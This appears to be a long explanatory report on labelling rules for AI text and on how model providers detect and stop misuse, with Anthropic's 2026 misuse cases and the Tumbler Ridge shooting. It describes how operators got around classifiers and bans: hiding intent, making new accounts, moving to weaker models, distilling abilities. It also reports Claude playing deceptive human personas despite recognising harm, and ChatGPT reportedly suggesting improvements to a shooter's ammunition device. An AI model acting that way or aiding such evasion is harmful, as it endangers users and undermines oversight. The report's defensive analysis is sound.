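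The code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that marking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). But 200 tokens is about 150 words, so most social media posts and many phishing emails are too short to need a mark.

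Signatories must offer a free way to detect their marks, but the code lets them restrict text detectors to verified experts as long as the results remain unreliable. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's detector is open to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to selected businesses. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* says different providers' watermark detectors must work together by 2 February 2027.

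Under the final code, logging and fingerprinting are optional, and neither can replace the marks. A provider that keeps logs must record only the output and let users control what it stores and for how long.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's list, which it keeps updating, did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they comply.

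### When a publisher needs a label

The label has to be visible without special software, so a publisher can't rely on the hidden watermark to inform readers. The duty covers text that is open to a fairly large and indefinite audience, is meant to inform the public, and deals with a subject such as politics, health, security or the economy. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision would need a label on a newspaper's website, but not if a chatbot showed it only to the user who had asked for it. The rule also excludes fantasy novels and most advertising.

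Newspapers will often be able to avoid the label through the exception for human review. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, including its facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. A person or organisation must also take legal responsibility for publication, and the European Commission says their identity and contact details should be easy to find.

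Readers therefore can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article, since a model may have drafted every word before an editor checked it. A label mainly means that nobody has taken responsibility for checking the text. This seems a sensible priority for news, where accuracy matters more than who wrote the text, but it won't satisfy readers who want to know how much of their newspaper a machine wrote.

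Under the rule, the French advertising agency that used Claude to write for fake news sites would now have to label each article on a matter of public interest unless a competent person had reviewed it. The agency could evade the rule by falsely claiming to have reviewed the articles, and an investigator would probably need editing records to disprove the claim.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

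A provider must tell users no later than the start of the conversation that they are talking to a chatbot, and a line buried in the terms of use does not count. It can leave out the notice only if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would already realise that they were talking to AI. The duty would plainly apply if a company offered dating apps in the EU like the Chinese studio's, which passed off AI personas as human.

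The duty covers only direct conversation between a machine and a person. In the romance-baiting operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers pasted victims' messages into ChatGPT and sent back its suggestions. The worker had to be told that ChatGPT was a machine, but the victim did not, because the victim was corresponding with a person. The worker was committing fraud whether or not a machine had written the messages.

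### China and the United States

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers of chatbots and writing tools to put a visible label in or around the text these tools generate. Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata recording the text's origin. The Measures have no general exemption for text that an editor has reviewed. A provider may supply text without the visible label if a user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep records for at least six months.

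The Chinese measures also give online platforms a larger role than the EU does. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and add a visible notice where they find one. If a file has no label but shows other signs of AI generation, they must tell readers that it is suspected AI content. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve providers' marks, because a site that merely distributes other people's content is not a deployer. The Chinese approach can cover AI text whose author hides its origin, but platforms can also mislabel human writing, for example when they rely on a detector that gives a false positive.

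The United States has no equivalent federal rule for text. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that two labelling bills introduced in Congress in 2023 did not pass. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and sound, but does not cover text. Under a 2025 amendment, the Act takes effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules.

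California has separate rules for conversation. Since 2019, it has been illegal there to pass a bot off as human in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote. The law covers only accounts that are almost entirely automated, so it does not cover workers who send a model's text themselves. Since January 2026, companion chatbot providers have also had to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

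The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on consumer reviews bans reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. A real customer can still ask a chatbot to improve an honest review, but adding an AI label does not make an invented customer's review legal. For fraud, this seems better than a labelling requirement because it forbids the deception itself.

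### Do labels make text less persuasive?

If people trust machines less than human experts, a label might protect them from machine-written persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), which *PNAS Nexus* published in February 2026.

The researchers had GPT-4o write one message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, and corrected any factual errors. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. The researchers randomly told each participant that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

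On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. Most participants believed what the researchers told them about the author (94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human label), but the labels made little difference to how much support rose.

| Comparison | Difference in support (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
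| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |

The first comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of a labelling law, since human writing would normally carry no label. At the lower end of the interval, a label would remove 1.73 of the 9.74 points, or about 18% of the message's effect. The study rules out a large protective effect on messages like these, but not a small one. Labels may have made little difference partly because 31% of participants who saw no label already thought AI had written the message.

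The second comparison is more relevant to influence operations, which present machine text as the work of a person, but the evidence is less firm. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who did not believe the label, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants also responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points.

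The label's wording may also matter. Participants read that an "expert" AI model had written the message, which sounds more impressive than the "AI-generated" label a publisher might use. The study also used subjects on which few people have firm views, and tested single messages rather than conversations, which have proved more persuasive.

### Trust and sharing

Labels can still affect how people judge a text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys earlier experiments. In one, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI than when the same arguments were labelled as coming from a human. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent, but were just as willing to use or share the advice.

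These results need not conflict with the PNAS Nexus experiment, because people may criticise an argument and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how much the messages persuade them. In their own experiment, the label also did not significantly change people's judgements of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

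Labels may affect news differently. Gallegos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Readers assumed that AI had done all the work. The bare label "AI-generated" could therefore penalise a publisher for limited and careful use of a model.

Readers may also direct that distrust at the wrong texts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 240 of 1,000 articles are machine-written and 20 of those are deliberately deceptive. If every honest publisher labels its machine-written articles and no deceiver does, 220 articles carry a label, and all 20 deceptive ones are among the 780 that don't. Readers who took the label as a warning about deception would be suspicious of the 220 honest articles.

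### Accountability and the people who will not label

Gallegos and colleagues note that labels can still help people decide what to read and may limit the spread of machine-written material, though they tested neither effect. Some readers may also want to know whether they are dealing with a person, even if the answer does not change their opinion of a policy.

A legal duty to label also makes it easier to hold a business responsible. An authority can fine a publisher for leaving out a required label without proving that the article was false or influenced anyone. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Labelling an article does not exempt its publisher from other laws, such as those against defamation.

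A labelling duty works best against organisations that regulators can identify and fine. A newspaper or an advertising agency has reason to comply, but someone who already risks prison for fraud is unlikely to worry about leaving off a label. Much of the text used in fraud also falls outside the duty, because the European Commission does not count private correspondence as published.

This objection applies less to the marking duty, because the provider adds the watermark without needing the fraudster's cooperation. If a scammer uses Claude or ChatGPT to write a long message and sends it unchanged, the watermark may survive. An email service with access to the right detectors could use it as one sign of fraud among others, though many legitimate messages would carry the same watermark. The duty is much less effective against groups that run open-weight models privately.

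## What can the companies that run the models see and stop?

Providers stop many openly harmful requests and can find patterns that no single request reveals, but determined users often return under new names. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well with requests whose purpose was not visible. Providers have also begun to limit some powerful abilities to users they have vetted. All of these measures require providers to examine private conversations, and since a mass shooting in Canada, people have disagreed about when a company should tell the police what it finds.

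### From a request to an investigation

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to build a web page that looks like a bank's login form. The first safeguard is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse some requests. Its response can depend on the whole conversation, including any instructions from the business that built the app. But the model usually has no information about what the same person asked elsewhere, and a false explanation for the request may change its answer.

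A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, such as phishing or ordinary web design. A provider can run one on the request before the model answers, and another on the answer before the user receives it. If a user persuades the model to answer a request it would normally refuse, a classifier can still block the exchange. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have real-time checks that block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft.

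A probe examines the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing text. Developers train the probe on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. A simple probe multiplies each number x by a learned weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Companies can check for misuse with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. They may also detect a subject that the wording disguises. But a probe can miss misuse that is unlike its training examples. Anthropic has expanded its probes to cover warning signs that Guru and colleagues found in their study of banned accounts.

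The provider can also look for patterns across an account's requests. A copied login form might be for a staff training exercise, but it looks more suspicious if the same account has asked for thousands of messages telling customers to log in. Shared payment details or internet addresses can link one account to others.

Human investigators can add evidence from outside the service. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one French advertising agency, partly because the sites shared hosting. Some of them had also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A classifier could not have found these connections from any single article. But investigations are slow, so a provider can investigate only a small share of its users.

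### Why people check the flags

Because misuse is rare, these classifiers have the same problem with false alarms as AI-text detectors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones.

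A second, more careful check can reduce the number of flagged conversations. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and discards 99% of the false ones, 810 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones remain. Reviewers could read those conversations, but more than half would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Together, the two checks would miss 190 malicious conversations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag activity for trained staff to review. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and a method for matching known files. Staff assess the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.

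Besides bans, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and blocks on sharing particular content. Users can appeal, which matters because a mistaken flag can cut someone off from a tool they need for work.

### What got through in Anthropic's cases

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show where these safeguards worked and where they failed.

| Case | What the safeguards stopped | What got through |
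|---|---|---|
| Iranian spyware developer | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | More of the requests whose purpose was not visible |
| Chinese police surveillance | A first request for a report on potential unrest | A later version that named ten private citizens for "control" |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Help with covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas | Profiles of possible recruits, messages and live translation |
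| Central African radio | A request to name real people as militants | Broadcast scripts and staff contracts |
| Bird flu research | High-risk work on the stronger models | Planning and data analysis on weaker models |
| Chinese dating apps | Almost nothing in the sampled exchanges | Messages from personas that posed as human |

In several cases, Claude refused the most obviously harmful part of an operation and the operator continued with the rest. Its refusal to name people as militants may have protected them from arrest or violence, but the radio station could still broadcast propaganda without that help.

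The refusal rate of nine out of ten comes from a single case, and Anthropic does not say how many requests it covers. If there were only ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. An attacker can also keep trying, and ten independent requests with a 10% chance of success each would give a 65% chance of at least one success. However, an honest programmer would rarely receive nine refusals in ten requests, so the refusals give the provider a reason to examine the account.

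The dating apps were harder to catch because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, but that does not explain every failure. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude still replied in character. Some of the users involved had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Better information alone would not have prevented those failures.

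Ordinary-looking requests caused similar trouble in a Russian procurement case. The buyer used Claude to request quotes and write tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. In briefings to a director, the buyer described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. An investigator could understand the purpose by reading the requests and briefings together, but not by checking a single request for a quote.

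Safeguards on stronger models seem to have limited some misuse. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but did the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked it on better ones. Anthropic judged that the researcher mostly got clerical help. The Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards degraded its results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less protected. Strict safeguards on one model therefore protect its abilities, but may send users to a model with weaker safeguards.

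### Bans and new accounts

A ban removes an account, but the person behind it can try to open another. The operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news campaign used 29 accounts, and the Iranian spyware developer used free accounts registered to 16 separate organisations. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

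A case from May 2026 shows that a ban can stop an operator for only a few days. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks carrying the traffic. The operator regained access within days, then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

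Anthropic therefore tries to recognise an operator's behaviour as well as the account. Reused instructions or an unusual routine can reveal a returning user who has changed name and address. The company also tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation and ban them together. Banning them together should catch more returning users than separate bans, but nobody can count the ones it misses.

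Even a temporary ban can interrupt an intrusion or delay a campaign past the election it was timed for, but it can't disable finished software such as Mali's surveillance platform.

### Tips from other companies

People often use several services for one operation, so each company may hold only part of the evidence. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform who appeared to be running a coordinated campaign in Kenya. Anthropic investigated, found an operator using Claude to write batches of political posts, and removed the account. Without the tip, Anthropic might have mistaken the posts for the shop advertisements the same person was also writing.

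AI companies also get tips from outside the industry. The research group All Eyes on Wagner helped Anthropic find the operator behind the Central African broadcasts and independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed information to the AI companies whose models the studio had used for other jobs, and to Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

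Companies usually share indicators, such as web domains, internet addresses and account names, that others can search for in their own records. An indicator is most useful soon after an investigation, because an operator can replace a domain for a few dollars. But if one company wrongly links a person to an operation and others act on the tip without checking it, that person could lose several accounts at once.

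### Intent and vetted access

Some requests are useful to both honest and malicious people, who may word them identically. Two researchers in Anthropic's biology cases used Claude to study venoms and toxins. One was building a collection of molecules for new painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also covered targets linked to paralysis. Both researchers worked on state-supported programmes, and one of them asked Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports.

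Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while the researchers were studying new compounds. A stricter classifier might have stopped them, but it would also have stopped people developing painkillers. Anthropic concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

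The theoretical limit on AI-text detectors applies here too. If malicious and honest requests are identical, any classifier that blocks half of the malicious ones must also block at least half of the honest ones. To tell them apart, the provider needs other information, such as who the user is, where they work and what else they have done.

Anthropic argues that the riskiest abilities in advanced biology should be offered only to trusted users, with enough data stored to notice misuse. Cybersecurity has a similar problem, since attackers and defenders both look for flaws. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now routes higher-risk security work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using its models. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model further, giving access only to selected partners. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted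 Access for Cyber, in which people verify their identity to use its models for more sensitive security work.

Vetting may work better for security than for biology in one respect. A security tester can show that a company has given permission to test its systems, but a biologist usually can't prove what someone will later do with a result.

Anthropic also uses identity checks outside these programmes. When it detects signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require users to verify their identity and ban those who fail. This makes false accounts more expensive, but a genuine identity document shows only who someone is. One of the Chinese students who used Claude to search for unknown flaws had interned at a security company, which might have looked like a qualification on an application.

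Restricted models also give criminals a reason to attack the organisations that have access to them. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the attacker had already stolen working keys to several providers' models from one AI vendor. The attacker had also got past automated identity checks on financial and shopping sites, so a provider can't rely on such checks alone.

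### Where the provider's view ends

A reseller buys access to a model and passes on requests from its own customers, sometimes without the provider's permission. One unauthorised reseller that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. To the provider, they looked like one user with very mixed interests. Patterns across such an account are much less informative, and banning the reseller affects every customer, including any who did nothing harmful.

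When someone steals an access key, an investigator may need the owner's help to separate the thief's requests from legitimate ones, and the owner may not know about the theft.

Some business customers use services with zero data retention, in which the provider does not keep their requests and answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, because they handle private records. Automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives, but investigators can't read the conversation later or compare it with others, so they can miss a pattern of misuse. After Anthropic's bans in the virus case, researchers on the platform continued to reach Claude through partners with this arrangement.

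The provider of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it when they run it privately. Companies can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it said was using the answers this way. According to Anthropic, a model trained on such exchanges can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing this copying, but the concern would apply even if it did not.

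Most public evidence about these safeguards comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and in its biology cases it withheld the names of institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists. Outsiders therefore can't check much of that evidence. Anthropic's report includes unflattering details, such as the dating-app replies and the return of banned users, which makes it more credible than a list of successes. But it gives neither the share of misuse that the safeguards catch nor the share of bans that are mistaken, and readers would need both to judge how well the safeguards work.

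Outside evidence supports some individual findings. Anthropic's account of a commercial surveillance vendor matched what the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported in 2023 from a leaked brochure. The match helps confirm what the vendor was selling, but not how often Claude refuses requests like the vendor's.

### Who reads the conversations

People may tell a chatbot about an illness, a crime or a plan to leave their job. At OpenAI, automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and staff may read the conversations these systems flag. The company says its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality rules. Users have to trust this description and the companies' accounts of how well their safeguards work.

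Companies can answer some questions about misuse without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, then groups similar ones and describes each group without private details. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. These groups could reveal that hundreds of accounts are asking for nearly the same advertising text, even if each request looks harmless. Group totals are also enough to estimate what share of conversations concern elections.

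Aggregate analysis still requires a machine to process private text, and a summary could include an identifying detail by mistake. It also works poorly for finding one dangerous person, because the minimum group size that protects privacy hides unusual cases. Somebody has to look at the accounts to find out who is behind a suspicious group.

A provider may even hold conversations from people who never chose to use its model. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. The requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and camera footage of a person being tracked in Chengdu. Anthropic's investigation exposed the practice, but it also involved analysing the data of customers who did not know Anthropic had it.

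### Tumbler Ridge and when to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. The reviewers made no referral because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

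The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public and then shared with the police. The company's automated detection and ban had worked in June 2025, but its system for recognising banned users failed to detect her return.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers now allow for the fact that someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. This suggests that the old threshold was a large part of the problem, though nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented an attack the following February. A new threshold also does nothing about old cases unless somebody reviews them again, which OpenAI later agreed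 to do, according to CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*

Many people write about violence but very few commit it, which makes it hard to decide which users to refer to the police. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten of the users will later attack someone. With a strict threshold, the reviewers might refer 100 accounts, including three of the future attackers. With a looser one, they might refer 2,000, including eight. The looser threshold would give the police a chance to stop five more attackers, but would also mean referring 1,895 more people who would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police respond, since a short conversation does much less harm than an armed raid.

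Civil-liberties critics object to making companies responsible for this decision. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that liability for failing to report private chats would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. An opinion article in The Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, similarly argues that a Canadian bill on chatbots would give companies a reason to report too much, because their duties would be unclear and penalties could reach 3% of global revenue. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police visit.

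OpenAI replies that it contacts the police only when there is a credible and imminent risk to other people, and that it does not report most bans to them. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. These limits answer part of the objection, but the company still writes the criteria and can change them, as it did before Tumbler Ridge.

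A law could set the threshold instead. The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw told 620 CKRM that a legal standard would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If so, a reporting law would make the rule public and enforceable but might not lead to a referral in a case like this one. Global News reported that Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the country could protect people from imminent harm and still protect their privacy if the thresholds were appropriate. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants regulators to examine the design of chatbots and the companies' safety decisions, and warns against relying on reports to the police.

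Its argument about design matters because the dispute is also about what ChatGPT told the shooter. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), *Mother Jones* cited unnamed sources in reporting that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made and later suggested improvements. If that is accurate, ChatGPT also failed to refuse when it should have, and a better rule for contacting the police would fix only part of the problem.

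OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but the company has resisted requests for records. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

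On 3 December, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's arguments for keeping the chat logs sealed, including one based on Canadian privacy law. The judge noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the logs. They are due for release on 8 December, with conversations about weapons and explosives withheld and some narrower redactions. The public will then be able to read much of what the shooter and the chatbot wrote to each other and judge the decision not to call the police.
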